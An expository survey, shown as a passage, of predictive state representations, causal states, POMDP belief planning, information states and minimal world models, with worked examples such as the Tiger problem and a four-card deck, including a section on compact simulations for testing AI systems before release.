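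Zhang and colleagues also describe causal states as the coarsest bisimilar grouping, but this is true only if the grouping has to predict every observation. In their bisimulation example, a robot washing dishes can ignore the wallpaper, whereas causal states that predict everything the robot sees must include information about it. Their formal definition also groups pasts by joint forecasts of future actions and observations, so it describes the joint process under a particular policy and not the environment's interface.

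The later papers treat these separately. Rosas and colleagues credit Zhang and her co-authors with relating bisimulation to computational mechanics. They then show that any model whose state an agent can compute as it goes along reduces to the epsilon-transducer by bisimulation. Baltieri and colleagues state the relation to PSRs most directly, and cite earlier papers that had noted it. They interpret an environment's epsilon-transducer as an idealised PSR that uses all tests, whereas a practical PSR selects a finite set. They also define tests for the agent's side, based on the probability of future actions given future observations.

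### Learning from data

Littman and colleagues hoped that PSRs would be easier to learn than POMDPs, because a PSR's state consists of predictions about actions and observations, which are tied to the data more directly than hidden states are. They left it to later work to show whether an experimenter could learn a PSR simply by counting. *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset* (James and Singh, 2004) divides the problem into finding the core tests, which it calls discovery, and estimating the weights. The method needs a reset that returns the system to an earlier state, so that the experimenter can repeat tests from the same starting point.

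Boots and colleagues solve most of both problems together with a spectral method, so called because it relies on a standard decomposition of matrices. The hidden bit shows the principle. An experimenter re-tosses, notes the reading, and then tries the two core tests, sometimes with an extra "hold, read 1" in between. With enough data, the joint frequencies approach these values:

| Later events | Re-toss gave 1 | Re-toss gave 0 |
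|---|---|---|
| Hold, read 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Hold, read 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Hold, read 1, hold, read 1 | 0.365 | 0.045 |
| Hold, read 1, hold, read 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The matrix in the lower two rows equals the unknown update weights multiplied by the matrix in the upper two rows, so multiplying the lower matrix by the inverse of the upper one recovers the weights. They are 0.91 and −0.09 for "hold, read 1", and 0.09 and 0.09 for "hold, read 0". These are the weights in the earlier update formula, and the experimenter got them from counts alone, without assuming a hidden bit.

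In practice nobody knows the core tests in advance. Boots and colleagues start with many more tests and classes of histories than they need, then apply a singular value decomposition to the table of their joint frequencies to find the few weighted combinations of tests that account for nearly all the variation. The state becomes a list of the values of those combinations, which may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Because the method does not improve a guessed model step by step, it cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

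The estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true parameters as the data grow, up to a change of coordinates that leaves every prediction the same. The guarantee requires a system of finite linear dimension, and tests and histories rich enough to reveal that dimension. The experimenter must also be able to sample starting histories from a fixed distribution, for example by resetting the system. Without a reset, Boots and colleagues cut one long record into pieces and treat each piece as a fresh start. They describe the result as only approximately correct, because earlier actions influence which histories come later. With limited data, the learned model can also produce negative probabilities, which they avoid by imposing a small positive minimum.

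Boots and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square arena with coloured walls and a central obstacle. The robot's camera returned 768 colour values at each step, and the robot had six possible combinations of moving and turning. They trained the model on 10,000 random seven-step trajectories. Because the same image would hardly ever occur twice, they replaced individual tests with smooth features of observation sequences. They then planned in the learned model and ran the resulting policy in the original simulation, where its performance was close to a bound on the best possible. They reported that no earlier algorithm for learning PSRs had produced a model accurate enough for planning. However, the robot explored only one simulated room and started from random positions, which makes data much easier to gather than from one continuous stream of experience in the world.

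Rank remains useful in learning theory. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) defines a linear PSR by the ranks of a series of system-dynamics matrices, one for each step of an episode. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that, given enough data, a learner will come close to the best answer with high probability.

### What neural networks kept

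Recurrent neural networks, which carry a list of numbers from step to step and update it with each input, became the more common tool for problems with rich observations. Linear PSRs probably lost ground because they assume linear predictions and features chosen in advance. The ring of 20 bits needs about a million core tests, while a network can learn a compact nonlinear update. For camera images, the designer of a PSR has to choose the features by hand, as Boots and colleagues did, while a network can learn them. Networks lack the convergence guarantee, however.

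A recurrent network is close to a PSR in form. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a unifilar model with continuous states, because the old state and the new input determine the next state. They train the network to predict the next observation and reward from the history and the current action. As with language models, predicting one step ahead is enough, provided the state updates correctly. For example, for the hidden bit after a re-toss that reads 1, the probability of two more 1s is 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.73, the value in the matrix.

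Zhang and colleagues then look for causal states inside the trained network, either by grouping its internal states into the fewest clusters that still predict well or by training a small additional network to do the grouping. They report that the method recovers the true causal states in grid mazes simple enough for those states to be known. When the set of states is finite, they can also graph the transitions and find a policy with a standard shortest-path algorithm. In a 3D maze and in Atari games with flickering screens, they use the continuous state because there may be infinitely many causal states.

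Both Zhang's network and the robot's planner needed a reward signal in addition to the observations. Littman and colleagues considered only prediction and gave their systems no reward. Boots and colleagues added a reward, computed as a weighted sum of the entries in the learned state using weights the designer specifies.

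## What must be added to a theory of prediction to get a theory of choice?

An agent that tracks the causal state of its environment can forecast the result of any plan. To choose between plans, it also has to know what each result is worth and how to weigh a reward now against a larger one later. Control theorists had a method for this long before computational mechanics existed. They treat the agent's belief about the hidden state as a state the agent can observe, then solve the resulting decision problem. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to Karl Åström's 1965 work.

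### A decision problem over beliefs

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explained the method to AI researchers. They define a POMDP by its hidden states, actions and observations, together with three functions:

- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to s′;
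- R(s, a), the average immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The agent begins with a belief b, which gives each hidden state s a probability b(s). After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief in s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The sum is the probability of arriving in s′, and O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a) makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

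Once the agent has this belief, nothing else in its history would improve its estimate of the hidden state. The next belief therefore depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the agent can treat beliefs as the states of a new decision problem. The reward in the new problem is the average of R, weighted by the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn rewards just for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model. When it believes with probability 0.9 that it is in some state, it is there nine times in ten, so ρ is the reward it will get on average. If the model is wrong, ρ may differ from the average reward.

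The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, then gives the value of each belief:

V(b) = maxₐ [ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′)].

- V(b) is the largest total reward that the agent can expect if it starts from belief b.
- ρ(b, a) is the reward it expects from the next action.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The effect is the same as if the process had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.
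- Pr(o | b, a) is the probability of observing o after action a, and V(b′) is the value of the belief that would follow. The sum is the average value of the agent's next belief.
- maxₐ selects the action with the highest total.

A predictive model supplies Pr(o | b, a) and the next belief b′. An epsilon-transducer or a PSR could supply them too, using its own state in place of b. A theory of choice adds a reward, a discount factor and a rule to maximise expected discounted reward.

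Because V appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by working backwards. With one step left, the value of a belief is the best immediate reward. Those values give the values with two steps left, then three, and so on. If γ is below 1, these values converge.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, but the agent does not know which. Opening the reward door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

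As with the readings of the hidden bit, the belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. Each sound changes the odds by a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7:

| Lead of one side | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door | Probability that the next sound comes from the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
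| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 0.846 |

With one step left, the agent should open a door only if the expected reward exceeds the −1 it would get for listening. If p is the probability it assigns to the tiger being behind the other door, the expected reward for opening is 110p − 100, so p must exceed 0.9. An agent that acted on the most likely state would open a door after a single sound and lose 6.5 on average.

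With two steps left, opening first is never better than listening first, even at a lead of two. Opening at that lead gives an expected 6.7, but the agent then knows nothing and its best last step is to listen, at −1, for a total of 5.7. If it listens first, it has an 83% chance of reaching a lead of three and opening for an expected 9.4, and a 17% chance of dropping to a lead of one, where it does best to listen again. The expected total is −1 + 0.83 × 9.4 − 0.17 × 1, or about 6.6.

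An agent that starts with no information and has three steps should listen twice. If the two sounds agree, which happens with probability 0.745, it should open a door, for an expected reward of 6.7. Otherwise it should listen a third time. The expected total reward over the three steps is about 2.7. Listening always gives a reward of −1, so its only benefit is that a sharper belief allows better decisions later, which V(b′) captures. The Bellman equation therefore accounts for information-gathering without treating it as a special kind of action.

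When the game goes on indefinitely with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two and then open the other door. An agent can follow this rule with five memory states, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right. A forecaster needs infinitely many states, because every lead gives a different probability for the next sound, as the last column of the table shows.

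The amount of memory an agent needs depends on the problem. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, which takes eleven memory states. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general bound on how large the best controller can be for a problem of a given size.

### Which rewards can a predictive state carry?

When the reward at each step depends only on the current action and observation, any state that predicts the observation also predicts the reward. The robot's planner in the previous section used a similar reward, which it could compute from its predictive state.

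Causal states can discard information an agent needs to earn a reward that depends on older events. Suppose a player watches ten tosses of a fair coin and then earns a point for naming the first result. The coin has a single causal state, so a player who remembered only that state would have to guess. One remedy is to make the reward part of the output, as Zhang and colleagues did and as Rosas and colleagues also allow. The causal states of the coin game must then preserve the first result until the point is awarded.

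The Tiger problem raises a different difficulty because the reward depends on a hidden fact. Whichever door the agent opens, it then hears the tiger on the left or the right with equal probability, so its observations never show whether it met the tiger.

The lists from the previous section, which give each test's probability of success from each hidden state, settle whether a predictive state can carry such a reward. Write the reward as a list too. For opening the right-hand door it is (10, −100), where the first entry applies if the tiger is on the left and the second if it is on the right. The test "listen and hear the left" has the list (0.85, 0.15), and the empty test, which always succeeds, has (1, 1). The reward is then a weighted sum:

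(10, −100) = 157.14 × (0.85, 0.15) − 123.57 × (1, 1).

The same weights convert the prediction for the next sound into the expected reward. At a lead of one on the left, for example, the expected reward is 157.14 × 0.745 − 123.57 = −6.5. If listening were right only half the time, every test would succeed equally often whichever door hid the tiger. No weighted sum could then equal 10 for one tiger position and −100 for the other, so the expected reward could not be calculated from the predictive state.

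*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) develops a general theory of rewards that an agent does not perceive. In its first example, Alice gives money to an anti-malaria charity to save a life, but she will probably never see the result.

In the worst case, there is no evidence about the reward. Kosoy imagines an agent that always sees the same thing and has two actions. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which and cannot find out by experiment.

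Replacing the true reward with its expected value given the history, here 0.5, is an incomplete repair because it preserves every policy's expected total but changes the regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns and what it would earn if it had known the environment from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent expects a total of 5, and an agent that knew the right action would expect 9.5. The true regret is therefore 4.5, but after the replacement both agents score 5 and the regret appears to be zero.

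Kosoy proposes attaching rewards to what an agent could in principle find out. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action, so any two different instrumental states assign different probabilities to the results of some experiment. Each state contains the same information as a row of the system-dynamics matrix, so two pasts in the same causal state lead to the same instrumental state.

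An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state and must be continuous and affine. Affine means that an even mixture of two states gets the average of their rewards. Kosoy requires this because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between the two states. Continuity means that differences that would show up only in the distant future have little effect on the reward.

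She proves that an agent can estimate these functions, and no others, by experiment. For every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end, and a way to give its results bounded scores whose average equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. In the Tiger problem, the agent can listen once and score +33.57 for a sound from the left and −123.57 for one from the right. The average score is 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right, which is the reward for opening the right-hand door.

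An experiment may destroy what it measures. In another of Kosoy's examples, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter to look inside makes the machinery thrash about and ruins the work, so the AI should experiment occasionally and keep the shutter closed most of the time. Kosoy shows that such an agent can still learn, at least when it observes the state fully and no mistake is irreversible. As the agent becomes more patient, meaning that its discount factor γ approaches 1, its average regret falls to zero as the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). With visible rewards, it falls faster, as the square root.

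Instrumental rewards exclude some goals that people find reasonable. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its body to save the person it protects. Once destroyed, the robot observes nothing, whether the person lives or dies, so both outcomes are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as on the instrumental state, like the payment in the coin game. Such rewards can make any policy optimal, which is a problem for inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. The later paper *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies the more practical case in which rewards are visible only some of the time, and agents may have to ask a human for feedback or switch on a monitoring system to see them.

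### Grouping pasts by the decision they call for

In the Tiger problem, a predictive state holds more information than the agent needs. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2009) builds this observation into computational mechanics by adding a utility function U(y, z), the payoff for acting on the prediction y when z happens.

His example is someone deciding whether to set up equipment outdoors. The payoff for setting it up is 1 in sunshine and −2 in rain, and the payoff for keeping it indoors is −1 in sunshine and 0 in rain. If the probability of sun is p, the average payoff is 3p − 2 for setting it up and −p for keeping it indoors, so setting it up is better when p is above one half.

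Brodu groups pasts in three ways. Iso-prediction states contain pasts with the same best predictions, such as one that gives a 60% chance of sun and one that gives an 80% chance. Iso-utility states contain pasts with the same best expected payoff. Pasts that give a 20% and a 60% chance of sun are in the same iso-utility state because both lead to an expected payoff of −0.2, although the decisions are opposite. Decisional states contain pasts with the same best predictions and the same best expected payoff.

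Two pasts in the same causal state give the same probabilities for z, so every prediction has the same expected payoff after either past. The best prediction and its payoff are therefore the same too. This means each decisional state is made up of whole causal states, and storing it never takes more bits than storing the causal state and can take fewer. For example, if snow damages the equipment just as rain does, a past that gives a 30% chance of rain and one that gives a 30% chance of snow are in different causal states but the same decisional state.

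Decisional states are still finer than choice requires, since they separate a 60% from an 80% chance of sun even when the best action is the same. In his squared-error example, Brodu groups causal states by expected value alone, although his definition would also require them to have the same variance.

A more serious limitation is that decisional states cannot always be updated from one step to the next. In the Tiger problem with one step left, the agent should listen whether the lead is zero or one. If it remembered only that it should listen, it would not know whether to open a door after another sound from the leading side, because the lead might now be one or two. Brodu acknowledges the problem, and in practice the user has to keep the epsilon-machine as well.

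He also assumes that decisions do not affect the system. This is reasonable for the weather but, as he points out, not for a doctor deciding whether to give a patient a drug.

### States that predict their own rewards

Subramanian and colleagues define a state that an agent can update and that takes account of its actions. They treat the system as a black box that receives an action and returns an observation and a reward. An information state is a summary of the history that meets two conditions:

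- it gives the same expected reward for each action as the full history does;
- it gives the same probabilities for its own next value as the full history does.

The Bellman equation then gives the same values whether one uses the information state or the full history. The proof works backwards from the last step. If the values agree from the next step onwards, the two conditions guarantee that they agree at the current step too.

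An information state does not have to predict the observations. Subramanian and colleagues describe a system with two parts that evolve independently, only one of which affects the reward. That part alone is an information state, even though it does not predict the rest of what the agent sees. Similarly, the dishwashing robot can ignore the wallpaper.

An information state can hold more than the best policy needs, because it must give the correct expected reward for every action, including those a good agent would not take. In the Tiger problem, the expected reward for opening a door is different for every lead, so an exact information state has to keep them all. The five-state controller is smaller because it was built from a solution to the problem, and it does not give the expected reward for opening a door at a lead of ten.

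An approximate information state predicts the expected reward to within ε and the probabilities of its own next value to within δ. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises the guarantee that the loss from planning with such a state is at most linear in the number of steps left, in ε and in δ, and is zero when ε and δ are both zero.

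For example, a model of the Tiger problem could treat every lead above three as a lead of three. This seven-state model would give rewards to within 0.6 and transition probabilities to within about 0.15. An agent that planned with it would still open a door at a lead of two, so it would lose no reward. The guarantee bounds the worst-case loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller.

As with a PSR, an agent can learn such a state from data, here by training a network to make both errors small. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) tightens the guarantee, and *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) applies the theory to agents that act as if their best estimate were certain.

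### The least memory that reproduces a policy

If someone has already chosen a policy, an agent that imitates it needs to remember only what affects the policy's actions. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how little memory this takes, and calls the policy to be imitated the expert.

In the main example, a robot sees two cues. One shows which of two sides to grasp an object from, and the other shows which of two slots to place it in. The robot then waits, grasps, waits again and places the object. During the first wait the expert does the same thing whatever the cues were, so the current action requires no memory. But the robot must remember both cues for later, which takes 2 bits. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, and after the placement none. If the slot cue appeared again just before the placement, the robot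 would not have to remember it.

Li and colleagues capture this with a relation they call compatibility. Two histories are compatible if they end in the same observation, the expert takes the same action after each, and they remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both. Continuations that can follow only one of the histories do not count, because the robot can then tell from the new observations which history it is in.

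Compatibility is not always transitive, however. Suppose three equally likely histories, A, B and C, have all led to the same waiting screen. After A or C, a red light comes on, and the expert turns left if the history was A and right if it was C. After B, a green light comes on, and the expert stops. A and C are incompatible, but B is compatible with both. The robot can store B with either A or C, which leaves two memory states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and takes 0.918 bits.

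Li and colleagues prove that when compatibility is transitive, its classes give the exact minimum, which is the average number of bits needed to identify the class once the current observation is known. Otherwise, the minimum is the smallest such average over all groupings that put only compatible histories together and that the robot can keep up to date.

A predictor does not always store this memory. In the example, a forecaster must separate B from A and C, because a different light follows B. It may not need to separate A from C, which is the only distinction the imitator has to make. Like the payment in the coin game, the expert's choice can depend on something that makes no difference to the environment's future.

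Li and colleagues also trained networks whose only memory was a small discrete code. In one robot task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, which affected the arm's movement but not the expert's choices. In theory, the networks needed zero bits of memory during the grasp, and they stored at most 0.10 bits. Networks that also had to identify the mass stored between 2.25 and 8.71 bits.

Learning was less reliable when the robot had to remember more for longer. On a standard memory benchmark, all 32 runs that required remembering two or three bits for 100 steps failed. The measurements can also underestimate memory. On a task that required 2 bits, a readout from a conventional recurrent network showed only 1.06, because the rest was in a part of the network's state that the readout did not measure.

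### Where the reward comes from

Agents with opposite aims can share an epsilon-transducer, as the hidden-bit environment showed. Kosoy's condition does not determine an agent's aim either, since the Tiger problem's payoffs satisfy it and so do the same payoffs with the two doors swapped. Brodu notes that the utility function "encodes external information not available in the original data".

Even if the observations include the reward, a theory of choice needs outside information about the agent's goal. The epsilon-transducer would predict the reward as accurately as the other observations, but nothing in the model determines whether the agent should maximise or minimise it.

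## How small can a world model be if it must serve any agent?

The Tiger problem showed that an agent with a known reward can ignore much of its environment. A designer who builds one simulated world to test many agents cannot rely on this, because the designer does not know what each agent wants or how it will behave. Rosas and colleagues ask how small the simulated world can be without any agent, however capable, being able to tell it from the original. Their motivation is AI safety. A developer could observe an AI system in a simulation before releasing it, but accurate simulations are expensive, which limits testing.

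The approach's name, "AI in a vat", comes from the thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible nerve signals to a brain in a vat. An agent affects the world only through its actions and learns about it only through its observations. It therefore cannot tell apart two worlds with the same interface, and the designer may use any model that generates that interface.

### World models and reductions

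Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot handling cards. A deck of four, two red and two black, is enough to show the idea. At each step the robot either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. It then sees the colour of the new top card, but not its number or suit.

A world model of an interface is a random sequence of states that meets two conditions:

- given the current state and action, nothing earlier affects the probabilities of the output;
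- given the history so far, the states up to now do not depend on actions the agent has yet to take.

The order of the deck meets both conditions. A record of everything the robot has done and seen also meets them, so every interface has at least one world model. The definition covers models of an outside mechanism, like the deck, and models of an agent's knowledge, like the record. If the next state depends only on the current state, action and output, the world model is the memory of a transducer.

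A reduction maps each state of one transducer to a state of another, using every state of the second. It must preserve the probability of each output after each action, the total probability of moving to each new state after each action and output, and the starting probabilities. Rosas and colleagues prove that a reduction leaves the interface unchanged.

The four cards can lie in 24 orders. The robot cannot tell one red card from the other, so a model that records only the colours has the same interface and needs six states.

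### Where merging stops

Bisimulation finds such reductions. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same output probabilities and, for each output, the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. To find the classes, one can start with all the states in one group, split any group whose states differ in these probabilities, and repeat until no group splits. The deck's 24 orders split first by the colour of the second card, which the next move reveals, and then by the colours of the cards below it, until there are six groups, one for each colour order.

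(The definition printed in the paper leaves out the output when it compares next states, although the proof uses it. Without it, one could wrongly merge two states that both toss a fair coin, where one moves to X after a 0 and to Y after a 1, and the other does the reverse.)

Rosas and colleagues prove that every reduction merges only bisimilar states, so merging all of them reduces a given transducer as far as possible. A different transducer for the same interface may still be smaller.

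A device with two buttons shows a redundancy that merging cannot remove. The left button reports which button was pressed at the previous step, giving 0 for left and 1 for right. The right button repeats the previous output. The device has to remember the last button and the last output, so it has four states. Below, state 01 means that the last button was left and the last output was 1:

| State | Probability that left gives 1 | Probability that right gives 1 | Probability of any output |
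|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are equal, so no two states are bisimilar. But the last row is the second plus the third minus the first. The same relation holds for longer tests, because the first press and its output determine the next state regardless of the starting state.

The canonical dimension of a transducer is the rank of this table when the table has a column for every test. If the transducer has n states, tests of up to n steps are enough to find this rank. The button device has canonical dimension 3, one less than its number of states.

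However, no ordinary transducer with three states can replace the device. Each of the device's four states corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the probabilities that left and right give 1, and these points are the corners of a square. An ordinary transducer's forecast after any history is a weighted average of its states' forecasts, which all lie within the square because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The weighted averages of three points fill a triangle, and no triangle within a square contains all four corners.

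Rosas and colleagues state that if a transducer's canonical dimension equals its number of states, no smaller transducer can generate the same interface. This is true if the smaller transducer must match the original from every starting state, but not if it only has to match one interface. Suppose a machine picks at random, at every step, between two coins that land on 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. It has two states and a canonical dimension of 2, but its output is a fair coin, which needs one state. The linear dimension, which counts only forecasts that follow from some history, is 1 here.

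### Models with negative probabilities

A generalised transducer can have negative numbers in its transition probabilities and starting distribution, but it must still give the correct probability for every output sequence. A model of the button device then doesn't need state 11. Whenever it would have entered that state, it instead puts a weight of 1 on state 01, 1 on state 10 and −1 on state 00.

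The device enters state 11 after a press of the right button that gives a 1. This is the matrix for that event:

| | From 00 | From 01 | From 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on 00 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight on 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrices for the other three combinations of button and output contain only 0s and 1s. If the device starts in state 01 and someone presses right, the weights become (−1, 1, 1). They add up to 1, which is the correct probability that the output was 1. If the next press is left, the output should be 1, since the previous press was right. The model assigns probability −1 + 1 = 0 to an output of 0 and probability 1 to an output of 1.

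The designer can therefore still calculate and simulate what an agent would observe, but cannot simulate the sequence of states, because nothing can enter state 00 with probability −1. No single state describes the device's situation, either. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the most compact models are the hardest to interpret.

Compactness here means having fewer states. The button model's matrices shrink from 4 × 4 to 3 × 3, but the model still needs two bits to record which of four lists of weights applies. For larger models, smaller matrices could save a lot of computation.

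A smaller model is also easier to find if it can be a generalised transducer. If the canonical dimension of a finite model is smaller than its number of states, a singular value decomposition of its table of test probabilities always yields a smaller generalised transducer. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary transducer. Even for hidden Markov models, which have no inputs, finding the smallest model is not a fully solved problem.

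### What an agent can learn

A world model is predictive if its state contains no information about future outputs beyond what is in the history. A model whose state is the deck's colour order is not predictive, because someone who knew that order could forecast every colour until the next shuffle, while the robot has to wait to see each one.

The central theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that merging the bisimilar states of any predictive world model gives the epsilon-transducer. A predictive state adds no information about the future beyond what the history gives, so every state that can occur after a history must give the same forecasts as that history. Each state therefore belongs to exactly one causal state, and merging the states with equal forecasts gives the causal states.

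An agent's Bayesian beliefs about the hidden states of any transducer form a predictive model, so they reduce to the epsilon-transducer too. A robot that reasons about the 24 orders of the deck and one that reasons about the six colour orders end up distinguishing the same situations. There are eleven:

- one before it has seen any card;
- two after it has seen one card, which may be red or black;
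- two after it has seen two cards of different colours, in either order;
- six in which it knows the whole colour order.

Each card goes to the bottom of the deck and comes round again, so the robot has to remember the order of the colours to forecast the second pass. Rosas and colleagues say that it needs to remember only how many red and how many black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, but that is enough only for the first pass.

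As with epsilon-machines, predicting can take more states than generating, and a generalised transducer can need fewer than either:

| Number of states | Four-card deck | Two-button device |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 24 | 4 |
| After merging bisimilar states | 6 | 4 |
| Smallest generalised transducer | 6 | 3 |
| Epsilon-transducer | 11 | 4 |

Rosas and colleagues interpret the theorem as setting the limit of what an agent can learn about an environment through a given interface. For example, the robot can learn the order of the colours but never which of the two red cards is on top, because no sequence of actions and colours gives any information about that. They add that the beliefs of any optimal predictive agent must eventually reach the epsilon-transducer.

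That is a limit on what an agent could know, and real agents may know less. The theorem assumes that the model generates the interface exactly, and it does not cover how much experience an agent would need to learn the right probabilities. A smaller model might be enough to test a particular agent if the designer knew how that agent behaves.

### Running a model backwards

After an agent causes an accident in a simulation, the designer may want to know how it happened. One way to find out is to start from the bad state and step back through the states that could have led to it, looking for the point where the accident became likely.

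With a complete record of the actions, this is possible for every transducer, because Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the previous state. A reversible transducer can do it one action at a time. Rosas and colleagues prove that a transducer is reversible exactly when

Pr(state | next state, all actions) = Pr(state | next state, current action).

Models without actions always meet this condition. So do models in which the next state and the current action determine the previous state. If the robot could only move the top card to the bottom or the bottom card to the top, each action would undo the other and the deck would be reversible.

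Shuffling can break the condition. If the cards start in a known order, their order just before a shuffle depends on how many moves came earlier, which can't be inferred from the shuffle or the new order. If the deck starts out shuffled, every order is equally likely before every shuffle, and the condition holds. The delay channel also fails the condition because, run backwards, it would emit each input before receiving it.

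For models that are not reversible, the designer can still calculate a retrodictive belief, which is a probability distribution over the starting state given everything that happened afterwards. Rosas and colleagues compute it together with the ordinary belief, using a matrix that gives the joint probability of the starting state and the current one. Suppose an agent in the hidden-bit environment holds and reads a 1, then re-tosses and reads a 0. The matrix is:

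| | Bit is now 0 | Bit is now 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit started as 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bit started as 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Adding down the columns gives a probability of 0.1 that the bit is now 1, and adding along the rows gives a probability of 0.9 that it started as 1. Rosas and colleagues suggest using such beliefs to find starting conditions that tend to lead to dangerous behaviour.

### Splitting a model into modules

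All the models so far have a single list of states, which grows quickly when several things change at once. *From monoliths to modules* starts from the rule for joining two transducers, where the first turns inputs into outputs and the second receives both the inputs and the first one's outputs. Each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each transducer, so its number of states is the product of theirs. Each of its matrices is the Kronecker product of one matrix from each transducer, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

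The paper's example is an agent that moves around a grid. One transducer tracks its horizontal position and another its vertical position. On a 100 by 100 grid, a single model needs 10,000 states, and its full transition matrix for each action has 100 million entries. The two transducers have 100 states each and matrices of 10,000 entries each. Beliefs about each coordinate can also be updated using only the part of the history relevant to that coordinate.

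To reverse this and split a large transducer, the paper introduces two measures. Intransducibility, which requires access to the hidden variables, detects when no transducer that respects the order of time could generate a given set of variables. When only the inputs and outputs are available, a measure of "acausality" serves the same purpose. The paper also shows when blocks of a network can be merged without changing the interface.

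The method covers only feedforward networks, in which outputs do not influence later inputs. It can split an environment into parts that pass signals in one direction, but it cannot split a loop in which two parts keep affecting each other. The paper leaves loops to later work.

### Models that are only approximately right

Two networks trained on slightly different data will probably not learn exactly the same interface. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether models of similar interfaces must have a similar structure.

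Cifuentes defines an ε-reduction as a reduction in which the starting probabilities may be off by up to ε, and so may the probabilities of the output and the next merged state for every state and action. The error is measured in total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. When one reduction follows another, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. After n steps, the probabilities of output sequences differ by at most (n + 1)ε.

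Small differences at each step can add up over long periods. A machine that emits a 1 with probability 0.001 at each step is within 0.001 of one that always emits 0, but over 10,000 steps their outputs will almost certainly differ. Cifuentes therefore also uses a distance that discounts later steps by a factor γ, and proves that an ε-reduction changes the interface by at most ε/(1 − γ)².

Ordinary transducers can behave identically without having similar structure. In Cifuentes's example, two machines each output a blank, then a random bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then the same bit for ever. The first machine tosses a single coin and stores the result. The second draws two secret bits, and the button pressed at the second step decides which one it reveals and repeats. An agent cannot tell the machines apart. But when the second machine holds the bits 0 and 1, it would output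 0 for one button and 1 for the other, and the first machine has no state like that. Cifuentes proves that no transducer is an ε-reduction of both unless ε is at least 1/2.

Linear transducers, which like generalised transducers allow negative weights, are much more stable. If an interface has finite linear dimension and a second interface's output probabilities are always within ε of the first's, then for small enough ε a linear map turns the smallest linear model of the second into that of the first, with an error of at most 2Γε. The constant Γ depends on the first interface and is large when that interface is close to having a smaller linear dimension. For example, Γ would be large for the hidden bit if its readings were wrong 49 times in 100. The result covers only the smallest linear models. Cifuentes found no uniform bound for larger ones with the same error measure.

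The epsilon-transducer is less stable because it has a state for every distinct forecast, however unlikely the history behind it. For example, a coin might be fair except that it gets stuck on 0 forever if its first 20 tosses are all 0. It differs from an ordinary fair coin with a probability of about one in a million. But its epsilon-transducer has a state that always gives 0, while the fair coin's only state gives 0 half the time, so any reduction from one to the other has an error of at least 1/2.

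Cifuentes restores stability with a stricter comparison, which requires two interfaces to allow exactly the same histories and give forecasts within ε of each other after every history. If ε is also less than half the smallest difference between the forecasts of any two causal states, the epsilon-transducer of one interface has an ε-reduction to that of the other.

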